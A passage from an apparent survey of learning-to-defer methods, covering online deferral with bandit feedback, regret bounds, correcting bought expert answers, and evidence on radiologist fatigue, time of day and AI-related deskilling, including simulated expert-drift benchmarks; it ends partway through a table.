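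Bary and colleagues used real human answers. On CIFAR-10H, their system's best accuracy was 99.57%, compared with 92.39% for the classifier alone and 98.95% for always consulting the most accurate person who had labelled the image. The system deferred about 5,600 of the 9,000 test images. On ImageNet-16H it reached 99.40%, but the classifier alone scored 99.14% and the system deferred only about four images in 200. The people had judged noisy versions of the photographs while the classifier was given clean ones, so the ImageNet-16H result is weak evidence of how the two would share the same task. The system's accuracies on both datasets are somewhat optimistic because they are for the cut-off that gave the highest score.

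The main CIFAR-10H result used each person's whole record except the test image, about 20 answers per category or 200 in all. When Bary and colleagues shortened the records, accuracy fell gradually, and at around 15 answers per category, or 150 in all, it dropped below the 98.95% of the most accurate annotators. That is a demanding baseline, because selecting those annotators requires perfect knowledge of who is most accurate. Still, 150 answers is three times as many as the simulated newcomers gave in the CIFAR-10 test by Tailor and colleagues, which fits the expectation that real people's strengths are harder to detect.

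The method also assumes an expert is equally good at every case with the same label, whether the image is sharp or blurred. Bary and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and Strong and colleagues' skill estimates share it. Tailor and colleagues' refinement can partly avoid it by relying on similar warm-up cases.

### Simulated queries and real requests

In the experiments with a known source of answers, no method requested an answer from a person. In three of them a program generated each answer, and Bary and colleagues looked up answers that people had recorded years earlier. A look-up costs nothing and always succeeds. These experiments can therefore show how many answers a method would have used, but not what it would cost to get them.

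The argument for reweighting holds for real people as long as they answer every request, because it relies only on knowing the chance that each answer enters the data. If people skip requests, that chance is lower than the algorithm assumes. In the example with 200 scans, suppose expert A ignores half the requests about faint scans. The weighted total falls from 140 to 115, and A's estimated accuracy falls from 70% to 57.5%. Researchers can correct the estimate if they record the skipped requests, unless A tends to skip the scans that A would have got wrong.

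The query counts carry over only to experts with similar patterns of skill, and even then the saving in money may be smaller than the saving in queries. DeSalvo and colleagues' algorithm picks different experts for different cases and uses each answer before it decides on the next query, so a hospital would need all its radiologists on call throughout training. If the hospital sent requests in batches instead, the weights would still be correct, but the query probabilities would be out of date, and the algorithm would probably buy some unnecessary answers.

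The least certain result is the number of answers needed from a new expert. Simulated specialists make this number too low. Bary and colleagues avoid that problem by using human data, but each CIFAR-10H worker's record and the answers used to test it came from the same 15-minute session. Their test shows that 150 to 200 answers can predict how a worker performs within that session. A warm-up on old cases would have to predict how an expert performs over a whole shift with real patients, even though the warm-up answers affected no one.

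The conformal method keeps its practical advantage because a team can add a person's record without retraining, whether the answers are old or new. The savings during training would be easiest to check with language models as the experts, a use that DeSalvo and colleagues suggest. A team could run each model only when the algorithm selected it, then compare the cost and resulting accuracy with those of random selection.

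## Learning from experts who are consulted live, one case at a time

A deferral system can also learn while it runs, from the results of its own decisions. It then uses live answers instead of stored ones, but gets much less information about each case than a training table would contain.

### The online protocol and regret

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* studies this setting for classification. Each round has four steps.

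1. A case arrives, along with a list of the experts who are available.
2. The system answers the case itself or sends it to one of those experts.
3. The system learns the result of that action.
4. It updates its rule before the next case arrives.

In the third step, the system receives only *bandit feedback*, meaning it learns the result of the action it took and nothing about the alternatives. The name comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), because a gambler at a row of them sees only what the chosen machine pays out.

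Suppose a system sorts news stories into four topics and can ask three experts. Each row of an ordinary training table contains the true topic and all three experts' answers. In online learning, if the system answers "markets" and is wrong, it doesn't learn which of the other three topics was correct or whether any expert would have known. If it defers to the second expert, it learns only whether that expert was right and what the consultation cost.

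*Regret* measures what the system loses by having to learn this way. Let $\ell_t(a)$ be the loss from action $a$ on case $t$, $a_t$ the action the system took, and $R$ a class of rules. After $T$ cases, the regret is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a_t)\;-\;\min_{r\in R}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(r(x_t)).$$

If a system makes 2,000 errors in 10,000 cases and the best rule in the class would have made 1,000, its regret is 1,000, or 0.1 per case. Researchers look for algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than the number of cases, because the regret per case then shrinks towards zero.

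### Why a system needs to test an expert it no longer uses

Suppose a system stops deferring a common type of case because, in its past results, its expert was right 70% of the time and its classifier 80%. The expert then takes a course and improves to 90%. Over the next 10,000 of these cases, the system gets about 1,000 fewer right than if it had deferred them all. It cannot detect this from its feedback, because the classifier is still right 80% of the time, as the system predicted.

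The system can find out only by *exploring*, which here means deferring a few cases as a test. Say it switches to the expert if at least 42 of 50 tests come back right. An expert who is right 90% of the time passes with a probability of 94%, and one who is still at 70% passes with a probability of 2%. Over 10,000 cases, the results depend on how often the system tests:

| Share of cases tested | Cases needed for 50 tests | Right answers gained if the expert is now at 90% and passes | Right answers lost if the expert is still at 70% |
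|---|---|---|---|
| None | never finishes | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 10,000 | 5 | 5 |
| 2% | 2,500 | 755 | 20 |
| 10% | 500 | 955 | 100 |

If the expert has improved, testing 2% of cases, for example, gains five right answers from the 50 tests and 750 from deferring the remaining 7,500 cases. If the expert hasn't improved, it loses 20 right answers over 200 tests. Leaving aside the small chance of a misleading result, testing 2% of cases is better than not testing if the chance that the expert has improved is above about 2.6%. Testing 10% is better than testing 2% only if that chance is above about 29%.

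If the system makes the opposite mistake and switches to an expert who is still at 70%, it observes the expert's result on every case and soon has enough evidence to switch back.

A low-regret guarantee is only as demanding as the set of rules the system is compared with, so a system can meet it and still miss an improvement in the expert. Suppose that over 20,000 cases a classifier is right 80% of the time throughout, while the expert is right 70% of the time in the first half and 90% in the second. Always using the classifier gives 16,000 right answers, and so does always deferring (7,000 + 9,000). A system that never defers therefore has no regret compared with either fixed rule, but switching to the expert at the halfway point would have given 17,000 right answers.

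### Learning with random decisions

The algorithm in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* explores at random. It gives each available action a score, which is a weighted sum of the case's features, and treats each label and each expert as a separate action. It usually takes the action with the highest score, $a_t^*$. With probability $\gamma_t$ it instead picks from all $K_t$ available actions with equal chances. The total probability of taking action $a$ is

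$$q_t(a)=(1-\gamma_t)\,\mathbb{1}[a=a_t^*]+\frac{\gamma_t}{K_t}.$$

The algorithm then divides the feedback by the probability of the action that produced it, as *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* does with bought answers, so results from rare actions get very large weights. In the analysed version, the exploration rate $\gamma_t$ falls as $t^{-1/3}$, reaching about 2.2% by the 100,000th case. With four labels and three experts, each action other than the current favourite then has a 0.3% chance of being chosen, and its result gets a weight of about 325. Over those 100,000 cases, the system would make about 3,200 decisions at random. The schedule is a compromise, since more exploration would cause more errors and less would make the estimates noisier.

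Slower exploration also means the system takes longer to discover that an expert has improved late on. At the exploration rate reached by the 100,000th case, it would need about 16,000 more cases to test a particular expert 50 times.

The paper proves that the expected regret grows no faster than

$$(BN^{3/2}\rho+1)\,T^{2/3},$$

up to a constant. $N$ is the number of labels plus experts, $B$ limits the size of the weights, and $\rho$ limits the size of the features. If the number of cases grows 1,000-fold, the limit on total regret grows 100-fold, so the limit per case falls to a tenth. The guarantee needs a lot of data before it says anything useful. With seven actions and $B=7$, a value the paper shows to be large enough for its purposes, the expression exceeds the number of cases until $T$ passes about two million, even if the omitted constant is 1.

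The paper also proves a faster rate, proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, under a "concentrated-score" condition, which requires one action (predicting a label or asking an expert) to have almost all of the total score. A label's score is its probability of being correct, and an expert's score is one minus the expected cost of asking. The label probabilities sum to 1 and no expert can score above 1, so an expert can never have more than half of the total. The condition can hold only when one label is almost certain and every available expert is nearly always wrong or very expensive, so the faster rate doesn't apply to streams where deferral is useful. The paper describes the condition as a theoretical low-noise case and does not claim that its experiments meet it.

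### Experts who change and experts who react

The $T^{2/3}$ guarantee allows experts to come and go and their accuracy to change, but with two restrictions. The first is that a single linear rule must achieve the lowest possible surrogate loss on every case. This rule is fixed and depends only on the features, so the best action can change over time only if the features signal the change. In the earlier example, the system would need a feature showing that the expert had taken the course. Without this restriction, the bound has an extra term that can grow in proportion to the number of cases.

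The second restriction is that the cases, the experts' availability, their costs and the label probabilities must follow sequences fixed before the system makes any random choice. These sequences can vary in any way that does not depend on what the system does. This allows for an expert whose accuracy falls every afternoon, but not for one who tires because the system keeps sending cases or who looks harder at a case after learning that the system deferred it. The paper gives clinicians' fatigue as one reason for its approach, but the guarantee covers only fatigue that would have occurred whatever the system did.

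This restriction is needed because regret compares different rules on the same sequence. Suppose a radiologist is right on 90% of the first 100 cases she receives in a day and 60% of the next 100. If a system sends her 200 cases, her accuracy is 75%. If a rule had sent her only every second case, she would have read 100 and been right on 90% of them. The regret formula still uses 75% for that rule, because that was her accuracy on those cases when she read all 200. If experts react, low regret on the observed sequence does not show that the system chose well.

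The experiments did not test reactions either, because no person answered a case while the system ran. In the main test, the system sorted 100,000 news stories from the Reuters4 dataset with help from three simulated experts. Each expert began with perfect knowledge of two topics and guessed on the other two. During the run, their strengths gradually shifted to different topics, and their availability varied at random. The paper reports that the system sent most deferred stories to experts who were good at the topic, and that its accuracy rose. The exploration schedule implies about 6,100 random decisions, including half of the first 400. The tested version also updated the weights differently from the version in the proof, so the regret bound does not strictly apply to it.

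Another test replayed the CIFAR-10H answers of three pooled groups of annotators. After the researchers added errors, each group was right on only 43% to 45% of images. The system scored 65.2%, compared with 61.5% for a simple rule that deferred to a random expert whenever the classifier's confidence was below 50%. The system deferred about 95% of the images and the simple rule about 55%, so the result is mainly evidence that the system learned which expert to ask. The experts' skills and availability stayed fixed throughout the test.

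### Buying an answer and then correcting it

Ordinary deferral uses the expert's answer as it stands. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* considers numerical predictions, such as tomorrow's temperature, and lets the system correct an answer after buying it. If the system's own prediction is $h$ and the expert's answer is $m$, the final prediction is

$$\hat y=m+\Delta(m-h).$$

The system must choose both the expert and the correction function $\Delta$ before it receives the expert's answer. In the experiments, $\Delta$ is a cubic polynomial, which can remove a constant error, rescale the expert's disagreement with the system, or make a more complicated adjustment. The system learns a separate correction for each expert from that expert's past answers and a shared correction from all the experts' answers, then mixes the two according to how well each has worked for that expert. The shared correction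 helps when an expert has few past answers.

The system gets more feedback here than in the classification paper. It receives the true value after every case, so it can always measure how good its own prediction was. The only feedback it lacks is the expert answers it did not request.

Learning to correct an expert makes it harder to judge whether the expert is worth asking, because the value of asking changes as the system learns. Suppose the system's own forecasts have an average squared error of 4. The expert's forecasts run 2 degrees too warm and also have random errors with an average square of 1, so their average squared error is 5. With a fee of 0.5 for each consultation, the total loss from an uncorrected answer is 5.5, so asking is not worthwhile. Once the system has learned to subtract 2 degrees, the total loss falls to 1.5 and asking is worthwhile.

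The difficulty arises while the system is still learning. If it makes no correction to the first answer and subtracts half a degree from the second, the expected costs are 5.5 and 3.75. Their average is about 4.6, which is worse than the cost of 4 when the system relies on its own prediction. A system that judges the forecaster by this average will stop asking, so it gets no more answers to improve the correction and never reaches the cost of 1.5.

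The paper's algorithm, Response-Aware UCB, tries to estimate the expert's loss after the best correction instead of the current one. UCB stands for "upper confidence bound", a family of methods that try an option when its plausible best result would beat the alternatives. Each expert $j$ receives the score

$$S_j=\hat L_0-\hat W_j-\beta_j+b_j,$$

where $\hat L_0$ is the estimated loss of the system's own prediction, $\hat W_j$ is the estimated loss after the best correction, $\beta_j$ is the fee, and $b_j$ is a bonus for uncertainty. The system buys from the expert with the highest score, provided that the score is positive.

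Past losses still include the effects of poor early corrections. The paper proves that their total effect grows only with the logarithm of the number of purchases. The algorithm makes the bonus large enough to cover this effect, and it gives less weight to results from purchases made when $\hat W_j$ was very uncertain. The regret then grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}\log(T+1)$, measured against an ideal decision-maker who knows all the probabilities and picks the best expert and correction for each case before seeing the answer.

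This guarantee relies on fixed relationships between the features, the best corrections and the resulting losses. The bonus shrinks as the system requests answers and does not grow again while an expert goes unconsulted. The algorithm could therefore miss the expert's improvement from 70% to 90% in the earlier example, unless the features revealed it. The paper also assumes that requesting an answer changes neither the answers nor the outcome. That is reasonable for a weather model, whose forecasts don't affect the weather, but not for an expert who reacts to being asked.

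### Results against bandit baselines

The experiments in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* did not involve people. The experts were simulated sensors for a synthetic data stream and recorded temperatures from Melbourne, and frozen prediction models for recorded temperatures from Jena and Delhi. The paper compares its algorithm with seven bandit methods that use answers without correcting them. It also compares it with two ordinary UCB methods that were given the same ability to correct answers, which separates the benefit of correcting answers from the benefit of choosing better whom to ask. The costs below include squared error and fees.

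| Data stream | Never asking | Best of seven methods without correction | Best ordinary UCB method with correction | Response-Aware UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.109 | 0.083 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Melbourne | 5.401 | 4.614 | 4.491 | 4.491 |
| Jena | 4.182 | 4.022 | 3.728 | 3.728 |
| Delhi | 2.722 | 2.637 | 2.625 | 2.592 |

The new algorithm's cost was 1.7% to 7.3% lower than that of the best method without correction. On three of the four streams, an ordinary UCB method did equally well once it could correct answers, so the gain there came from correction. The special treatment of early errors helped only on the Delhi stream, where it accounted for most of a small gain. The danger it guards against is real in theory but had little effect in these tests.

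At the standard fees, Response-Aware UCB bought an answer for every scored case in Jena and Delhi. Those results show how well it chose and corrected experts, but not how well it decided when to do without one. A separate test on the Jena data raised the fee in steps to 50 times the original. The share of cases in which the algorithm bought an answer fell from 96% to 0.1%, and it had the lowest cost at every fee level. The researchers chose new settings for each level using separate validation data, so the test does not show that one fixed configuration could adapt to a change in fees.

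### The limits of exploration with people

Both papers simulate bandit feedback by hiding the answers the algorithm did not choose, so the experts respond immediately and the result arrives before the next case.

In medicine, the correct answer may not be known for weeks or months. Suppose the earlier system handles 100 cases a day and learns each result after 60 days. At a 2% test rate, it finishes 50 tests on day 25 but gets the last result on day 85, when it has already handled 8,500 of the 10,000 cases. If the expert has improved to 90%, the system gains about 167 right answers instead of the 755 it would gain without the delay. It also makes 6,000 decisions before the first result arrives, so an algorithm that explores heavily at the start would keep exploring all that time without learning anything. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* cites work by Lykouris and Weng on content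 moderation, where human reviews arrive after delays that depend on the system's own decisions.

Exploration also uses the expert's time. If an expert can review only 500 of 10,000 cases, 200 tests take up 40% of that capacity and displace cases on which the expert might have helped more. The limit also reduces the possible gain, because the system can't defer all the remaining cases even if the tests go well. In the Delhi temperature experiment, four of the seven methods without correction did worse than never asking an expert.

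Testing is ethically difficult because it may send a patient's case to the option that the system estimates to be worse. If the expert's accuracy is still 70%, 200 tests lead to about 20 additional wrong answers. The tested patients bear that risk, while later patients get most of the benefit. Exploration that includes every label is even harder to defend, because in a yes-or-no diagnosis with one expert, two-thirds of the random decisions would be diagnoses chosen without regard to the scan. A hospital could not responsibly use the published classification algorithm in that form.

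Medical researchers usually justify random assignment by uncertainty about which treatment is better. The same argument can support some test deferrals. If the 70% estimate is several years old, nobody can be confident that the expert is still worse than the classifier. The argument is much weaker if the estimate is recent and is based on thousands of cases.

A hospital could also restrict random choices to cases where the two options seem almost equally good. If their estimated accuracies differ by two percentage points, 200 tests would lead to about four fewer right answers, instead of 20 fewer. But this restriction would have ruled out testing the improved expert in the example, whose estimated accuracy was ten points below the classifier's. Recording the probability of each choice would help evaluators estimate how other deferral rules would have performed.

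A safer way to test that expert is to ask for a second reading while the classifier's answer still guides the patient's care. The hospital can score both answers once the true diagnosis is known. This takes expert time but does not replace the classifier's answer with one that may be worse. If the expert sees a tumour that the classifier missed, the hospital would have to act on it, so someone would need to review disagreements promptly. The readings also measure the expert's accuracy as a second reader, which may differ from their accuracy when they decide alone.

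## Experts whose accuracy changes over time

An online system that tests its expert can detect that the expert has changed, but the right response depends on the cause. *Expert drift* is a change over time in how accurately an expert answers the same type of case. There are three kinds.

| Kind of drift | What the expert's accuracy depends on | Effect of the deferral rule on it |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | The hour or the weekday | None |
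| Workload | How many cases the expert has handled since the last rest | Within the session |
| Practice and skill loss | Experience over months or years | Slow |

If an expert's accuracy varies with the time of day (clock drift), a timetable is enough to handle it. If accuracy falls as the expert handles more cases (workload drift), the system has to plan ahead, because each case it sends tires the expert a little. Slow changes in accuracy require new data and retraining. A system that takes over most cases may cause some of this slow change itself, because the expert gets less practice.

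### Fatigue in breast screening

Hours worked and cases read usually rise together, so a study has to separate them. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists in Norway's breast screening programme. They defined a batch as a run of readings without a 15-minute break. After adjusting for time of day and weekday, they estimated how sensitivity (the share of cancers a radiologist flags) and specificity (the share of healthy women a radiologist clears) changed with position in the batch.

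| Position in batch | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 94.8% |
| 60th | 87.7% | 95.2% |
| 150th | 85.9% | 95.9% |

Whether these radiologists got worse depends on how one weights their errors. At about 4.6 known cancers per 1,000 readings, the fall in sensitivity between the 10th and 150th positions means one more missed cancer in roughly 8,000 readings, while the rise in specificity means nearly 90 fewer false alarms. The usual system loss in learning to defer counts all errors equally, so by that measure the radiologists improved, and a deferral rule trained with that loss would send them more cases late in the batch. That would be a mistake if missing a cancer is more than about 90 times as bad as a false alarm.

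Sensitivity fell much more in the raw figures, from 93.2% for the first three readings in a batch to 83.7% after the 66th. Backmann and colleagues suspect that radiographers or the first reader had sometimes told the next radiologist about a suspicious case, and they left the first three positions out of the adjusted analysis. Anyone who fits a fatigue curve to a hospital's logs could mistake the effect of reading flagged cases first for a fresh reader's skill.

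Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied 360 experts in England who read the mammograms of more than a million women. Over a run of 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, the experts' sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) stayed level. The share of women they wanted to recall for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because of fewer false alarms. In one arm of the trial that supplied the data, the two readers read the same women's mammograms in opposite orders, and recalls fell for both, so the fall can't be due to more suspicious cases coming first.

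The English study has the better measure of missed cancers because it counted cancers that came to light within three years of screening, whereas the Norwegian study counted only those that at least one of the two readers had flagged. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the results. Readers in both countries may become less willing to recall women as a session goes on, with no change in how well they can tell cancer from healthy tissue. The same shift would lead to more missed cancers in Norway if its readers started from a different balance between missed cancers and false alarms. If so, a single accuracy figure can't represent a reader's threshold, which drifts during a session, partly resets after a break, and resets more fully after a night's rest.

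Laboratory studies show more of a decline than screening practice does. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) re-analysed six such studies with reading sessions of 27 to 100 cases. According to the Norwegian paper's summary, sensitivity fell during the longer sessions, which used chest and bone images, but not during the shorter ones, which used mammograms. Laboratory participants know that no patient depends on their answers, which may affect how hard they concentrate.

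### The time of day

Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues (2020) found the most striking effect of time of day, in *Impact of time of day on radiology image interpretations*. They analysed the readings of 197 radiologists in workshops, on test sets where a third of the cases were malignant. Mou and colleagues, who use the study to motivate their work on drift, report that specificity fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning.

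This result is weak evidence about a radiologist's ordinary day. Specificity fell in the workshops but rose with time on task in both screening programmes, where fewer than 1% of women have cancer. The comparison is also probably between different radiologists rather than the same ones at different hours. *Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (2020), a conference paper on the same database, counts 197 reading assessments, which suggests one per radiologist. In a smaller study, 69 breast radiologists read the same 50 mammograms at fixed hours between 7am and 8pm, and the title states the result: *Time of day does not affect radiologists' accuracy in Breast lesion Detection*.

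Records of routine work show small effects. AuntMinnie's *CT interpretation errors more common after hours* describes a study of 10,090 body scans read by 32 radiology fellows, who made errors that affected care on 2% of scans by day and 3% at night. *The "Hungry Judge" Effect on Prostate MRI Reporting* (Becker, Woo and colleagues, 2024) found that suspicion scores rose slightly through the day across 35,004 prostate scans. The study did not measure whether the scores were right, so this too could be a moving threshold.

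### Practice and loss of skill

The best-known evidence that AI can erode a doctor's skill comes from colonoscopy, where an AI tool marks possible growths on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied how 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres performed without the tool. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 unaided procedures in the three months before the tool arrived and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. This is a fall of six points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain part of the fall.

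A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same loss. It followed 13 doctors through a total of 5,013 procedures, before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The outcome was the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

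| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced group seems to have kept some of its gain, but after adjustment for differences between patients, its odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start. For the experienced group, the odds afterwards were 0.93 times those before (plausible range 0.76 to 1.12), compared with 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) in the Polish study. A loss as large as the Polish estimate is therefore unlikely for the experienced Norwegian doctors, but a smaller one is possible. The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors did their unaided procedures while the tool was in routine use, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it.

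Early exposure may even help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report better results from trainees who had learned with AI, though they studied only six doctors. All of these tools assisted on every procedure, whereas a deferral system takes whole cases away, which could have a larger or smaller effect on skill.

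### Planning around fatigue that the system causes

Zhang and colleagues built their method, FALCON (Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation), for workload drift. They simulate an expert whose accuracy $w$ depends on the number of cases $\rho$ that the expert has answered so far in a session of $L$ cases:

$$w(\rho)=\begin{cases}w_0+(w_{\text{peak}}-w_0)\left(\dfrac{\rho}{\hat\rho L}\right)^2 & \text{if }\rho\le\hat\rho L,\\[2ex] w_{\text{base}}+\dfrac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{\,k(\rho-\bar\rho L)}} & \text{if }\rho>\hat\rho L.\end{cases}$$

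The first line describes a warm-up, in which accuracy rises from $w_0$ to its peak after a share $\hat\rho$ of the session. The second line describes fatigue, which lowers accuracy along an S-shaped curve towards the floor $w_{\text{base}}$. The decline is half complete at $\bar\rho L$ cases, and $k$ sets its steepness. In one of the paper's examples, the expert starts at 90% accuracy, peaks at 100% and has a floor of 70%. In a session of 100 cases, that expert peaks at the fifth answer, and accuracy then falls to about 96% at the 20th, 83% at the 40th and 73% at the 60th.

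Because only deferred cases add to $\rho$, the best decision on one case depends on what comes later. For example, a session might have 40 cases and a simpler expert, who is right on 95% of the first 20 cases received and 70% of any after that. The classifier is right on 90% of the first 20 cases in the session and 60% of the last 20. A rule that defers whenever the expert is currently more accurate than the classifier defers every case and gets 19 + 14 = 33 right. Leaving the first 20 cases to the classifier and deferring the last 20 gets 18 + 19 = 37 right, because the expert has received no earlier cases and is still 95% accurate.

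FALCON learns to plan by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out decisions and makes those that lead to good results more likely. The setting is a *constrained Markov decision process*, a model of step-by-step decisions under a budget. At each step the system sees the case and the workload count, chooses the classifier or the expert, and earns one point for a right answer. A network with a memory of the session so far makes the choice. If $J_r$ is the expected number of points, $J_c$ the expected amount of deferral, and $d_l$ and $d_u$ its lower and upper limits, training maximises

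$$J_r-\lambda_u\max(0,\,J_c-d_u)-\lambda_l\max(0,\,d_l-J_c).$$

The multipliers $\lambda_u$ and $\lambda_l$ set the penalties for deferring too often and too rarely, respectively. When the system breaks either limit, the matching penalty rises until the system does better by changing how often it defers. To get a coverage of about 40%, Zhang and colleagues set the limits at 55% and 65% of cases deferred.

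Every training session uses a new fatigue curve, with its parameters drawn at random from set ranges, so the rule is trained on many kinds of expert. But its inputs do not include whether the expert's answers were right, so it can't distinguish a person who tires quickly from one who stays sharp, and has to use a plan that works reasonably well for the whole range. In the tests, training on the expert's exact fatigue pattern instead of the broad range raised the score by only 0.7 points at most, and made no real difference for the steadiest expert.

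The benchmark covers four image datasets, all with simulated experts. The scores are areas under the accuracy-coverage curve.

| Dataset | Best earlier method | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 71.01 | 74.01 |
| Chaoyang (tissue images) | 83.24 | 84.13 |
| Flickr10K (photographs sorted by emotion) | 63.26 | 64.40 |
| MiceBone (microscope images) | 84.61 | 86.08 |

To see where the gain came from, Zhang and colleagues gave an ordinary deferral system the same kind of memory but kept its usual training. The system improved when it deferred few cases but got worse when it deferred many, which is when fatigue builds up, so memory without planning was not enough.

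The simulated fatigue is far stronger than any in the screening data. On CIFAR-100, the simulated experts' accuracy falls from a peak of 80–100% to a floor of 40–50% within a session of at most 200 cases. The Norwegian radiologists lost 2.7 points of sensitivity over 140 readings, and the English ones lost none. Zhang and colleagues also ran what they present as real-world validation, using a curve from a 1997 study in which radiologists' performance fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. FALCON again came first. However, they applied the curve to simulated experts on the tissue images, so the test includes a realistic average decline but no answers from real experts.

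The model also leaves out recovery within a session, although the English readers partly recovered after 20 minutes' rest. It assumes that every case is equally tiring, but a deferral system tends to send experts the hard ones. Zhang and colleagues list this second simplification among their limitations.

### Following a drift curve

Mou and colleagues deal with accuracy that changes with position in the session, whatever the system does. The best rule is the standard one with a time index on the expert's side. It defers when

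$$P_t(m_t=y\mid x)\;\geq\;\max_y P(y\mid x).$$

The right-hand side has no $t$ because the task itself stays the same.

They tested two ways to learn this rule. The simpler one uses a single classifier with a separate deferral output for each position in the session, so a session of 50 images needs 50 deferral outputs. Each output learns how accurate the expert is at that position. For a 51st image, the classifier can only reuse the output for the 50th.

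The other design uses a recurrent network, which carries a summary of earlier steps forward. At each step, the network takes as input the case and whether the expert's latest answer was right. During training, the stored answers provide this result for every case. In use, the result is available only for deferred cases, so between deferrals the network keeps the last result it received. A system that rarely defers may not detect when the expert's accuracy recovers, which is another reason to explore.

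#### Photographs

For the first experiment, Mou and colleagues searched the 2,571 CIFAR-10H workers for people whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their session. They found 18 (0.7%) and modelled experts on three of them. Worker 454 was almost perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Worker 1004's accuracy dropped to about 15% for a short stretch in the middle and then recovered. Worker 54 improved, stayed near-perfect for a long time and then declined somewhat. The baseline is an ordinary system that ignores time.

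| Simulated expert | Ordinary system | One output per position | Recurrent network | Recurrent network without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 454 | 90.38% | 93.83% | 93.70% | 93.34% |
| Worker 1004 | 91.51% | 93.52% | 93.66% | 93.62% |
| Worker 54 | 93.93% | 94.86% | 94.84% | 94.80% |

Both designs gained between 0.9 and 3.5 points. The last column shows that hardly any of this gain came from feedback on the expert's performance. Withholding all feedback on whether answers were right reduced the recurrent network's gain by at most 0.36 points, and that largest reduction has a standard error of 0.21. When the expert's accuracy follows the same curve in use as in training, the position in the session is nearly as useful as information about how the expert is doing.

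Feedback helped more when the expert behaved in a new way. When accuracy dropped by an extra 15 points for five images, feedback added 0.58, 0.39 and 0.20 points for the three workers during the drop. Feedback helped least when it arrived late. For worker 454, delivering results only every ten images reduced the gain from 0.36 to 0.15 points, while reversing 30% of the results at random reduced it to 0.27.

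#### X-rays and tweets

The second experiment simulated a radiologist over a working week, with 14 possible findings on each chest X-ray. The measure was AUROC, the chance that an X-ray with a finding gets a higher score than one without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average AUROC over the findings was 0.792 for the ordinary system, 0.837 for the version with one output per position and 0.836 for the recurrent network. With a curve based on emergency work, the figures were 0.774, 0.807 and 0.806. The researchers trained a separate system of each type for each weekday, so these gains come from tracking changes within a day. When one system covered the whole emergency week, in sessions of 50 steps, the recurrent network's gain over the ordinary system shrank from 0.032 to 0.025.

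In the third experiment, the system sorted tweets into hate speech, offensive language and neither, with help from one of three simulated experts. The first expert's accuracy fell steadily from 100% to 55%, the second warmed up and then tired, and the third improved with practice from 65% to about 94% by the tenth tweet. The recurrent network gained 1.35, 1.33 and 0.88 points respectively over the ordinary system, and separate rules for each position gained 0.92, 1.22 and 0.40. Real practice takes far longer, so this experiment provides little evidence about improvement over months, when the system would also have time to retrain.

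### How realistic the drift is

Mou and colleagues amplified the drift in the X-ray experiment to make it a stress test. Before that step, the simulated radiologist's accuracy ranged from 69.5% to 88.5%, which matched real individuals across different findings. Afterwards it varied between 50%, which is chance level, and 100%. They took the shape of the curve from a study of how closely residents' draft reports matched the final versions, which is only loosely related to accuracy. The rise from 0.792 to 0.837 therefore shows that the methods can follow a strongly drifting expert, but it does not show how much a hospital would gain.

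The photograph curves have a different weakness because each comes from a single session. Worker 1004's mid-session lapse happened once, perhaps because of a distraction, but the simulation repeats it at the same point in every training and test session. A system can therefore learn when the lapse occurs and avoid it without any feedback. Worker 454, who produced the largest gains, passed only six of ten attention checks, which is below the cut-off for CIFAR-10H.

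In all three experiments, the expert's chance of being right depends on the step but not on the image or text. At any given step, these experts are therefore too accurate on hard cases, as are simulated experts with uniform noise.

To check this, Mou and colleagues replayed each worker's 200 actual answers in their original order. The recurrent network beat the ordinary system by 3.8 points for worker 454, 1.8 for worker 1004 and 0.8 for worker 54, though the last gain could be due to chance. These gains were close to the simulated ones. The system's accuracy was two to three points lower than in the simulation for the first two workers and about one point higher for the third, so the simulated advantage matched the replay more closely than the simulated accuracy did.

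The replay partly addresses the concern about hard images, because the answers reflect whatever the workers found difficult. It can't show that the drift would recur, because the curve used to train each system came from the same 200 answers used to test it. A fair test would take the curve from one session and the answers from another, but the published test has only one session per worker.

### Why a replay misses fatigue caused by deferral

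Each CIFAR-10H worker answered all 200 images in a row, with no classifier handling any of them. By the 150th image, a worker had already answered 149. If a new system had deferred only 30% of the images, the same worker would have answered about 45 by then and been less tired. The dataset doesn't include the answer the worker would have given in that state, so a replay uses the one given after 149 images.

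Suppose a worker labeled 200 equally hard images and was right on 95% of the first 100 and 75% of the last 100. Three deferral rules each send this worker 100 of the 200 images. The table shows the worker's accuracy on the deferred images.

| Images deferred | In the replay | Live, if time causes the decline | Live, if workload causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first 100 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
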